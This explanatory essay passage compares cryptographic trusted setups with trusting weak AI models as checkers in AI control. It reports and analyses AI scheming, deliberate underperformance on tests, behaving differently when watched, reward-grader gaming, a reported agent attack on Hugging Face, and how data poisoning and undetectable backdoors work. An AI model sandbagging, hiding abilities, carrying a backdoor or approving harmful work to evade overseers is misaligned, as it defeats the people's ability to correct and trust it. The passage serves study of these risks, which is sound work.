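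In both cases, the verifier's program worked as intended, but the teams gave it a verification key that contained the same value twice. The key was public, so anyone could have seen the mistake. zkSecurity admits that its own auditors could have missed it, since clients often ask them to review the code but not the final deployment.

The records of larger ceremonies also have gaps. Wang and colleagues found that many projects had not documented their ceremonies well enough for an outsider to write software to verify them. Many had not kept the intermediate results, and a few had lost even the final ones. Users of those strings have to take the organisers' word that the ceremony went as planned.

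### When the setup is malicious

A setup can also fail because the people who ran it wanted it to. The classic case is Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers that the US National Security Agency designed and that became an American and international standard. It uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of mathematical group. There is always a number s that turns Q into P, and anyone who knows s can predict the generator's output. Since encryption depends on unpredictable keys, that person can then read messages meant to be secret.

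Shumow and Ferguson pointed out this possibility in 2007. The agency replied that it had generated the points in a "secure, classified way". Documents that Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that Dual EC was part of a wider effort by the agency to weaken standards. Reuters reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator a default in one of RSA's products. In 2014, researchers showed how someone with the trapdoor could break the encryption that protects web traffic.

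In *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS* (2016), Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro cited Dual EC as motivation and asked how much security a proof system can keep if an adversary generates its common reference string. Part of the answer follows from the definition of zero knowledge, under which a proof reveals nothing if a simulator that doesn't know the prover's secrets can produce proofs that look just like hers. The simulator can do this because it generates the string itself and keeps a trapdoor, as in Canetti and Fischlin's commitment protocols.

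An adversary can therefore run the simulator, publish the string and keep the trapdoor. Nobody can detect this by studying the string, because the definition of zero knowledge requires a simulated string to be indistinguishable from an honestly generated one.

Could a cleverer design stop the adversary from using such a string to prove false claims? Bellare and colleagues proved that it couldn't, unless it gave up zero knowledge. Suppose that a system has zero knowledge and is also sound even when an adversary makes the string. Then anyone can test a claim without help from a prover:

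1. Run the simulator to get a string and its trapdoor.
2. Use the trapdoor to produce a simulated proof of the claim.
3. Check the proof as a verifier would.

The verifier accepts true claims because simulated proofs of them look like real ones, and it rejects false claims because the system is supposed to be sound even with this string. The procedure therefore tells true claims from false ones quickly and without a prover. This is possible only for claims so easy to check that they need no proof.

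Other combinations are possible. A system can keep zero knowledge under a malicious string and still be sound under an honest one, although the proof relies on a strong assumption about what an adversary must know to produce certain numbers. Designers who care more about soundness can preserve it under a malicious string by accepting a weaker form of privacy, in which the verifier can't tell which of two possible secrets the prover used. They can also build a system that has soundness and zero knowledge when the string is honest and falls back to this weaker privacy when it isn't. This last design needs no assumptions beyond those of an ordinary proof system.

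The first option matters most for Zcash, where a malicious setup might otherwise expose people's payments as well as allow counterfeiting. Fuchsbauer, in *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* (2018), showed that several practical proof systems keep their privacy if the prover first checks that the string has the right structure. Groth16 needed no changes, while the system behind the original Zcash needed four extra numbers in its string. The check matters because a malformed string can reveal what the prover wants to hide. Other researchers had shown this in a scheme for selling the solution to a Sudoku puzzle, where the buyer generated the string and a dishonest buyer could use a malformed one to learn about the solution before paying.

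The check protects the prover because her privacy depends on the form of the string, which she can inspect. It does little to protect the verifier against false claims, because that protection depends on nobody knowing τ, and inspecting the string can't show whether anyone does.

Fuchsbauer's work also shows how easily someone can guard against one kind of failure and miss another. He analysed what a malicious participant could do to the original Zcash system and adapted its setup in response, but Electric Coin Company later reported that his version had inherited the extra numbers that allowed counterfeiting.

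### Proofs without a secret setup

The surest way to prevent anyone from keeping a trapdoor is to use a proof system that doesn't need a secret. Its public parameters are random-looking values with no special structure, so designers can take them from a source that nobody could have rigged. Fuchsbauer gives two examples, the digits of π and the output of a standard hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable-looking value. If the designers of Dual EC had chosen P and Q this way, outsiders would have had good reason to believe that nobody knew the number linking them.

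This doesn't work for powers of tau. The numbers in the string have to fit a pattern, and nobody knows how to generate a hidden τ and a hidden τ² that match without knowing τ.

Giving up the pattern makes proofs larger and slower to verify. Wang and colleagues compare several ways of committing to a polynomial and proving its value at a point. With a powers-of-tau string, the proof is a single group element, and the verifier's work stays the same however large the polynomial is. Bulletproofs need no secret setup, but their proofs grow with the logarithm of the polynomial's degree (its highest power of x), reaching around 40 elements for a degree of about a million. This is still small, but the verifier's work grows in proportion to the degree, which is a serious drawback when the proof is meant to save the verifier effort.

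Behemoth, another system without a secret setup, keeps both proof size and the verifier's work constant. However, the prover's work grows almost with the cube of the degree, so doubling the size of the problem means nearly eight times as much work for the prover. Wang and colleagues judge systems without a secret setup to be clearly better for security, but understand why many projects accept a ceremony, since a few people bear the burden once and every later user benefits.

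A proof system with no secret setup has no trapdoor to steal, but its designers and programmers can still make mistakes. In June 2025, zkSecurity found a flaw in a Solana program that uses such a system for confidential token transfers. The program mishandled random challenges that the prover generates, which could have let attackers manipulate transfers undetected.

### Three separate assumptions

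Anyone who relies on a trusted setup assumes that at least one participant was honest, that the procedure was correct, and that people actually followed it. Each assumption can fail while the other two hold, and evidence for one is little evidence for the others. Zcash's 2016 setup would have produced the same extra numbers even with six thousand honest participants. Veil and Foom had a flawless procedure available, but it did not protect them because they left out a step.

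The three assumptions also need different kinds of evidence. The organisers of a ceremony can make a conspiracy less plausible by recruiting people who dislike each other, but they can never prove that someone deleted a secret. Mathematicians can prove that a procedure is secure, as long as the proof covers the exact procedure and contains no error. It is often easiest to check whether people carried out the procedure. At Veil and Foom, someone could have caught the mistake by looking at two numbers in what the teams had deployed.

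The same division applies to any part of a system that people trust because of something that happened earlier. Training a weak trusted model resembles a setup, and operators have to assume that nobody tampered with the training, that untampered training produces a loyal model, and that the model they are running is the one it produced. Carefully vetting the developers supports only the first assumption.

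## Trusting a model because it is too weak to scheme

The simplest reason to trust a weak model is that it would be no good at betraying its operators, whatever its aims. Shlegeris argued in 2023 that this was more or less the only sensible cautious way to decide which models might be scheming. Operators measure how well a model would scheme if it tried, and they trust the models that would be hopeless at it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

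1. A model can scheme only if it has certain abilities.
2. Tests show that this model lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore, this model is not scheming.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, and neither is about the model's aims. This is useful because researchers routinely test models' abilities, but Shlegeris knew of no reliable way to find out their aims. However, the argument gives operators no reason to believe the model's aims are good, and a model that is too weak to scheme might turn against them if it were more capable.

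The trusted model is the weak one because the more capable a model is, the harder it is to be sure that it can't scheme. Sorting models by whether we can be sure of this therefore produces a weak trusted group and a capable untrusted group. Redwood Research introduced Shlegeris's post by asking what happens if we can rule out scheming only in models that are too weak to do it. The answer depends on whether the argument's premises hold and whether a model that satisfies them is useful as a checker.

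### What a schemer has to be able to do

A schemer needs situational awareness, the ability to use facts about itself and its circumstances. A model that can't tell a test from real work can't identify when it could safely misbehave. A schemer also needs strategic planning to work out that behaving well today will give it more freedom later. In many imagined schemes, it must also coordinate with copies of itself without communicating. Testers can measure this ability with simple games, such as one in which two copies each choose a number between 1 and 1,000 and win only if they choose the same one.

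Shlegeris suggested testing the first two abilities with a multiple-choice quiz. It would cover how a hostile AI should time its betrayal and the model's own situation, such as how much of the code it writes is read by a person before being run.

A scheming model could deliberately give wrong answers, so he proposed fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The testers know the right answers, so they can train the model on some of the questions and test it on the rest. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to produce more correct answers. If the model already has the ability and is holding back, using that ability is an easy way to improve, so the training should bring it out.

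Suppose a model gets 25 percent on questions with four options, the same as guessing. After training on 500 questions, it gets 80 percent on 500 new ones. It can't have memorised those answers, so it either had the ability all along or picked it up quickly, and operators shouldn't trust it in either case. If it still gets 25 percent after training, they have much better evidence that it lacks the ability than they had from the first score.

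The method needs questions that testers can mark. They can mark a quiz, but it is much harder to judge whether a plan to deceive a company for six months would have worked.

### What developers have found

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit version of the incapacity argument as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. They argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans. They used five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, did not have both.

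Their conclusion allows for a model that schemes and fails, so it is weaker than the one Shlegeris wanted, which was that the model is not scheming at all.

Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining the argument. They thought only two of the stealth tests provided meaningful support for it. One requires the model to find an opportunity for subversion, take it and remove the traces, and the other requires it to word forbidden content so that an automatic monitor misses it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both, as expected of a model without much stealth. A third test involved long-term rule-breaking, but a model could fail it through bad planning alone. The remaining two counted slightly against Google DeepMind's claim. In one, models swayed people's decisions between 35 and 56 percent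 of the time without detection.

In nine of the eleven situational awareness tests, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues counted only about three distinct tests. The lower count matters because a capable model with an even chance of failing each test would fail all eleven about once in 2,000 attempts if they were independent, but would fail all three about once in eight.

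They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the specific skills tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. A model that understands its situation well might still fail to change a configuration file because it gives up easily or handles tools badly.

Google has continued to use these tests. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, although it also describes the stealth set as having five. Google judged that the model had not reached its critical level for misalignment, but it called the approach exploratory and did not tie the results to explicit criteria for accepting risk. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro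 Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* says that Google reported improvements and some impressive results in this area but considered the model too inconsistent to qualify.

Anthropic, another AI developer, has relied less on incapacity. Its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) lists the model's weakness at deception on complex tasks as one of several claims, along with its lack of consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic adds that it lacked high confidence in its attempts to draw out the relevant abilities.

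By Google's standard, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still incapable of scheming when Google assessed them. If a developer's strongest model is too weak to scheme, its operators can trust it on the same grounds as a weaker one, and they don't need the weaker one to guard against scheming. They have to distinguish between a strong untrusted model and a weak trusted one only when the strong model can no longer be judged too weak to scheme.

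It is also doubtful that leading models lack situational awareness. Many now recognise when they are being tested, which is one of the abilities a schemer would need most. A model can recognise a test even if it fails at a task such as editing a configuration file.

Google's rules already provide for models that are no longer weak enough to trust on that basis. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* described only an exploratory search for a basic level of reasoning at which a model might undermine human control. The April 2026 version added a formal level for stealth and situational awareness. Google accepts the risk from a model below all its levels because such a model should lack the abilities that severe harm requires. Once a model reaches the new level, Google can still accept the risk if the safeguards are good enough, or if the model is very unlikely to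 have the propensities that severe harm requires. The second option relies on evidence about the model's tendencies rather than its abilities.

### Failing on purpose

According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, a model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities may underperform because a high score could lead to more scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal. In some laboratory experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A low score can therefore mean that a model either lacks the tested ability or is hiding it.

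Google DeepMind acknowledged this problem, but Barrett and colleagues found that its safety case did nothing to rule it out. They considered the reasoning circular because a model with even modest strategic awareness would be able to fail deliberately and have a reason to, so taking the low scores at face value already assumes that the model lacks such awareness.

Shlegeris's reply to this objection is fine-tuning, which is a good reply when the test is a quiz. But the Google DeepMind case did not use fine-tuning or any other technique for drawing out hidden abilities. Adding it now would be awkward because the nine tasks are similar. A model trained on a few of them would learn the trick that solves the others, so its success would be weak evidence of wider awareness. The testers would need a larger and more varied set of tasks.

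The objection is also less convincing for weaker models. To fail on purpose, a model has to notice the test, work out which result would serve its aims and make its mistakes look natural. A model that regularly loses track of simple instructions in everyday work, where it has no obvious reason to hide its skill, is unlikely to manage all this during a test.

Evidence about how often models notice tests is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) measures the safety of AI models that give instructions to simulated robots. In dangerous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, it suggested that they suspected a test in 19 percent of single-turn episodes and 6 percent of episodes where they controlled the robot step by step. Most cases of suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes when it suspected a test and 39 percent when it didn't.

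That gap fits the worry that models behave better when they think someone is watching. However, the tasks that arouse suspicion may also be the most obviously dangerous ones, which would produce the same gap. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that it might be right to refuse, but it carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. These results cover only how the models behaved, so they don't show whether any model hid an ability.

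### Help from notes and tools

Shlegeris also considered whether a model that fails a test on its own could still scheme with help. He argued that extra tools are unlikely to make a model a secret schemer if it can't answer questions about strategy in a single pass through its network, even after fine-tuning. A language model produces text one token at a time, using one pass for each token. Operators can read whatever it writes down, so in his view a schemer would have to think through its strategy within one pass.

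This answer depends on operators being able to read and understand the model's notes. Developers now train many models by rewarding good results, and a model trained this way could learn to plan over many passes in text whose real meaning human readers miss. Outsiders often can't see the full notes either. In *SayDo*, the GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely to support firm conclusions, and Claude Fable 5.2 returned summaries. If a model can reason privately, testers have to measure what it can do with many steps as well as with one.

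The model's surroundings can also provide an ability that it lacks. Barrett and colleagues point out that a model doesn't need to discover how a company's security works if an employee has put the security documents in its prompt. A memory system can carry one session's discoveries into the next, and a series of steps that each look harmless can together cause harm. The researchers recommend testing the whole system that operators intend to use. Google partly accounts for this by giving models extra software and computing time in its evaluations.

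Operators who buy a model from someone else have less evidence about it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for its robots. Such a company could base its own safety argument on the developer's safety case for the underlying model, but the paper notes that developers do not currently share these safety cases with customers.

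A weak model that only checks work is easier to contain than a coding agent. Its operators can withhold tools and memory, and restrict its output to a verdict. But it has to read the strong model's work, and that text could contain facts about the company, or even a plan, that the weak model could never have produced alone.

### Harm without a scheme

Barrett and colleagues use two software failures to challenge Google DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system caused the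 harm without unusual stealth, and the usual checks failed to prevent it.

They also describe how an AI coding assistant could do something similar. The assistant changes a cloud service's settings and submits the change with a plausible summary. The automatic tests pass and a reviewer approves it, but the service later fails under normal use and disrupts the payment systems and airlines that depend on it. The assistant could cause this without stealth or situational awareness, though both might make it more likely.

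The incapacity argument covers only scheming, so it may reassure operators less than they expected. A weak model can pass every test of incapacity and still be incompetent. It might approve a disastrous update because the strong model added a persuasive but false explanation, and so help the strong model's scheme without scheming itself. A backdoor in the weak model is dangerous for a similar reason, since whoever planted it has already done the planning.

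### Able enough to check, too weak to scheme

A trusted model must be too weak to scheme but capable enough to recognise bad work. A program that approves everything meets the first condition but is useless as a checker.

It is hard for a model to be both too weak to scheme and capable enough to catch a stronger model scheming, because the two abilities require some of the same knowledge. Suppose the strong model copies a confidential file and then deletes one line from a log. To recognize the problem, the weak model has to know that the line recorded the copying and that someone might have read it. A model that understands this already has some of what it would need to know to hide its own actions.

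In a simplified example, a model's ability is a number from 0 to 100. A model needs an ability of at least 50 to catch the strong model's bad work, and scheming becomes possible at 60, so any model from 50 up to 60 is suitable. Tests can understate ability by as much as 15 points, because the model fails deliberately or because the testers didn't provide help that would have raised its score. Operators can therefore rule out scheming only if a model's test score is below 45, but they can rely on it to catch bad work only if its test score is at least 50. No test score meets both requirements, so operators can't identify a usable model even though suitable ones exist.

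If a model needed an ability of 65 to catch bad work, no model would be suitable, however accurate the tests were. The ability needed depends on how well the strong model can disguise what it does, so it will probably rise as strong models improve.

Abilities don't all rise together, so a model can be strong enough for its task and still too weak to scheme. The short program that checks a graph colouring is always right and can't scheme. A model trained only to find flaws in code might be good at that without having learned much about how AI companies monitor their models. Recognising a clever attack is also often easier than inventing one. The range of models that meet both conditions should therefore be widest for narrow tasks with clear standards, and narrowest when the weak model has to judge whether an unfamiliar plan is harmful.

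However, commercial pressure discourages such narrow models. Barrett and colleagues note that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make an AI product more useful, so developers are trying to add abilities that a model must lack for the incapacity argument to hold. Operators who want a checker without these abilities may have to train one themselves.

Checking other models' work also makes it easier for a model to betray its operators. Google DeepMind set its stealth requirement at the level of the most skilled humans because it assumed that a model would face oversight at least as good as employees face. A weak trusted model is itself part of the oversight. It could do serious damage by approving one harmful piece of work, and the approval would look just like an honest mistake. If it approved every harmful piece, operators would catch it by planting examples whose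 answers they know. To avoid being caught, it would have to tell the planted examples from the real ones, which takes situational awareness. The situational awareness tests therefore matter more for a checker than the stealth tests, but Barrett and colleagues reduced the situational awareness tests from eleven to about three.

### Weakness in cryptography

Cryptographers do not treat weakness as a reason to trust a party. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner assume that the arbiter in their exchange protocol is honest, even though he can decrypt a signature that Alice cannot. The colour-blind verifier is weaker than the prover, but nobody offers his weakness, which the test has to overcome, as a reason to believe him.

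In cryptography, the party assumed to have limited power is the adversary. Yao's protocol relies on limits to Bob's power, and an interactive argument on limits to a dishonest prover's. The incapacity argument depends on the same kind of assumption about the trusted party. In effect, operators treat the weak model as a possible adversary and rely on its lack of power, with no evidence that it is honest.

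Cryptographers can make this assumption safer by choosing a larger group or a longer key, which adds a little work for honest participants and an enormous amount for an attacker. In Ethereum's ceremony, for example, ordinary computers could contribute secrets that nobody knows a feasible way to recover. Operators can't widen the gap between a model's ability to check and its ability to scheme in this way, because a model that gets better at one will often get better at the other.

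Cryptographers also get better evidence from failed attacks than operators get from a weak model's failed tests. Breaking a well-known system can make a researcher's career, so years of unsuccessful public attacks are a good sign that the problem is hard. An intelligence agency might keep its success secret, which is one reason to leave a large security margin. When operators test a weak model, the model taking the test is also the possible adversary. A low score might reflect real weakness, but a model strong enough to worry them might get the same score on purpose.

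## Trusting a model because of its training history and tests

A model that is too weak to scheme can still carry a backdoor that makes it approve harmful work. If tests can't establish that a model is too weak to scheme, its operators need another reason to trust it. In both cases, operators have to ask how developers trained the model and what people found when they examined it.

Operators who treat training as a trusted setup have to trust the data that the model learned from, much of which strangers wrote and posted on the web. They also have to trust the training code and everyone who could change the code or the data. If the developer trained the model on the output of another model, called the teacher, operators have to trust the teacher too. Finally, they have to trust that nobody has altered or swapped the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, since training.

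Adding people makes a ceremony like Ethereum's safer, because one honest participant is enough to secure it, but makes training riskier, because an honest contributor does not cancel out a dishonest one. Suppose each of 1,000 people independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a saboteur. If they hold a ceremony, it is practically impossible that all of them are saboteurs. If each supplies part of a model's training data, the chance that at least one is a saboteur is nearly 10 percent.

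### Poisoned documents

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the attack impractical against large models because they train on so much text. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025).

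The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the pattern writes gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaves normally. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

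A hundred documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger marks noticeable damage, and the successful attacks produced increases of more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

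A weak model is therefore no safer from poisoning than a stronger one, at least in this range of sizes. The poisoned documents make up a larger share of a small model's data, but at 35 tokens in a million they would still be hard to find by reading samples.

Gibberish is a nuisance that operators would soon notice, and the team chose it because it is easy to measure during training. A backdoor in a checker would be more dangerous if it made the model approve any work containing the trigger. In a second experiment, which came closer to this, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on examples in which it refused harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. But this attacker has to reach the fine-tuning data, perhaps by infiltrating a contractor, and Souly and colleagues note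 that researchers know less about how practical that is.

More training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. In another experiment, the team taught a model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed the poisoned data into training. Because the team had only three such comparisons, they drew no conclusions about why the rate varied.

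A backdoor in the weak model can help a scheming strong model only if the strong model has the trigger and includes it in its work. A human accomplice could supply the trigger, or the strong model might have learned it in training if both models were trained on the same poisoned web pages.

### Traits from a teacher

A careful reader could find something odd in poisoned documents, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that one model can influence another through data that looks innocent. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. The experimenter tells a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, asks it to continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982, and then fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", although the fine-tuning data never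 mentioned cats.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model whose weights are public. Another group found it in an even smaller model. Cloud and colleagues did not find it when the teacher and student started from different base models.

Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. If that is right, a developer might avoid the problem by fine-tuning the original weights instead, which is more expensive. However, the experiments on OpenAI's models used the company's own fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish details of how it works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether LoRA explains those results.

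Operators have to worry that traits more harmful than a liking for cats could be passed on in the same way. Developers often make a small model by training it on a larger one's output. If the larger model is the strong untrusted model, or a close relative of it, then whether the weak model can be trusted may depend on the model it is supposed to check. Operators couldn't settle this by reading the training data, because the numbers in these experiments look like any other numbers.

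This gives operators a reason to prefer an old model as the checker. If its developers finished training it before the strong model existed, the strong model can't have taught it or written any of its training data. Human attackers could still have poisoned the old model.

### What inspection cannot guarantee

When operators are unsure of a model's history, inspecting the model itself may not show whether they can trust it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has kept back and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a secret mechanism and sells customers a small change to their applications, perhaps to the last digits of the loan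 amount, that guarantees approval.

In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a classifier and also produces a secret key. The second uses the key to make a slight change to any input so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and her co-authors proved two main results, which differ in what the tester can see:

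1. If the tester can only give the model inputs and look at the answers, a malicious trainer can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and the altered version disagree. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
2. If the tester can see the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer used, a malicious trainer can still plant an undetectable backdoor in certain simple kinds of classifier. The trainer runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one kind of classifier, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For the other, it assumes the same about finding a hidden group of fully connected nodes in a random network.

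The second result rules out a fast inspection method that is certain to find any backdoor in any model. Such a method would find these backdoors too, and so would solve problems that cryptographers believe nobody can solve efficiently. A rigged reference string is just as hard to tell from one generated honestly.

Both results concern backdoors that someone plants on purpose, so neither shows that ordinary models have them. The classifiers in the second result are far simpler than a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods have the same weakness. The first result applies to any classifier, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

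Operators could try to disable a backdoor without finding it. They could train the model a little more, but the paper shows that backdoors of the first type can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can work if the operators know how large the attacker's changes will be, but an attacker who knows about the noise in advance can use larger changes.

### How much an outsider can hide

An attacker who can only poison data is much less able to hide a backdoor than one who controls the training. The attacker needs a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the rule is a single phrase, a defender who discovers the phrase can block it, so an attacker would prefer a complicated rule that produces unlimited new triggers. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such a rule can't have the kind of secrecy that protects a digital signature.

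The attacker supplies examples labelled according to a secret rule, and training on them produces a model that follows it. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and recover a close approximation of the rule. If nobody could feasibly learn the rule from examples, training couldn't have installed it either. Kaneko's experiments on four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, fit this argument. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy, and neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard lattice problem.

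The defender's examples must include inputs that set off the backdoor. Defenders usually get these by trying to provoke bad behaviour or by investigating an incident, so operators vetting a new checker may have none. The proof also concerns recovering the attacker's rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover an insider who edits the weights or rigs the random numbers, as in Goldwasser's second result.

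How much operators can hope to learn by inspecting a model therefore depends partly on its history. If they have good reason to trust the people who ran the training, the main remaining danger is poisoned data, and a defender with enough examples can in principle work out what the poisoning did. If they don't trust those people, the theorem on undetectable backdoors applies in full.

### What auditors have found

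In an alignment audit, investigators check whether a model has aims its developers did not intend. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested such audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this aim. Four teams who didn't know about the aim then investigated the model, and three found it. Those three had access to the weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

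This success is compatible with the theorem, since Marks and colleagues did not use cryptography to hide the aim. The result is encouraging because an aim that arises by accident in training would have no cryptographic protection either. But in a trial like this, the model has a hidden aim to find. A real auditor who finds nothing doesn't know whether the model has no hidden aim or the search was inadequate.

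Later work suggests that a similar aim can develop during training without anyone planting it. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, has worked with OpenAI to study its models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, as training by reward continued, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what users asked for or what OpenAI's leaders said they preferred.

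Auditors can also have more material than they can analyze themselves. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators included two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, and Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher whom Shlegeris credited with the idea behind trusted and untrusted models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

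In an audit of this kind, the agent plays the role of the weak trusted model. If it overlooks a piece of evidence, the human investigators may never see that evidence, so they need reason to trust the agent, just as operators need reason to trust a checker. They have little reason to trust an agent that comes from the developer under investigation or shares the audited model's ancestry.

It is also unclear how far test results apply beyond the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings of a test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less dependable as evaluators move from a single model to a larger system and then to several agents working together. A weak model that only reads work and returns a verdict is at the easier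 end of this range, which helps the case for trusting it.

### What a training record can prove

Operators might get better evidence from a record of the training itself. In the simplest kind, the developer computes a short digital fingerprint of the data, the code and each saved version of the model, then signs the list of fingerprints. Anyone can later check whether those files have changed. The signature identifies who made the record, but a dishonest developer can sign a false one.

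Attested hardware reduces this reliance on the developer's word. If training runs inside sealed hardware, the hardware can sign fingerprints of the training program, the data and the resulting weights.

In a cryptographic proof of training, the developer convinces a verifier with much less computing power that the agreed procedure, run on the agreed data, produced these weights. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss such proofs as a remedy for the backdoors they construct. They note that the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, since a developer can plant a backdoor by tampering with those numbers alone. The verifier could supply the numbers, or the developer could prove that they came from a fair source. A group of servers could also generate them together, as long as at least one server was honest, which is the same assumption that setup ceremonies rely on.

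Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training does, which is another advantage of a weak model, since it takes less work to train. A harder problem is that the proof has to be checked against an agreed training procedure. This suits a client who is only renting computers, but not one who is also paying for expertise, because then the trainer decides what the procedure should be. The same problem arises with AI developers, who choose their own data and methods.

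Suppose a developer collects its data from the web, and the data includes 250 poisoned documents when the developer fingerprints it. The signature will be valid, the hardware will attest that the right program ran, and the proof will confirm that training on exactly this data produced exactly these weights. The model will still have the backdoor. All three methods can show that a developer followed a stated procedure, but not that the procedure yields a loyal model. Zcash's first ceremony had the same weakness, since its participants correctly followed flawed instructions.

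These records are still useful because they rule out secret extra training and swapped weights and connect an audit to the model in use. An audit of last year's weights is informative about today's checker only if the checker still uses those weights, and comparing fingerprints shows whether it does.

### Who vouches for the developer

The developer usually writes the training record, chooses the procedure and runs most of the tests, so these do little to reassure someone who doubts the developer. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same that month. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe a model's training, follow the decisions behind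 it and talk to staff.

With that access, evaluators could find out things that the finished model may not reveal, such as where its data came from and whether a larger model was used to train it. But outsiders would have to trust the evaluators. Someone who doubted Ethereum's ceremony could protect herself by joining it and adding her own secret, but joining a training run would not give a sceptic that protection.

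On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

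The right to publish was also in dispute. In the Reuters article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

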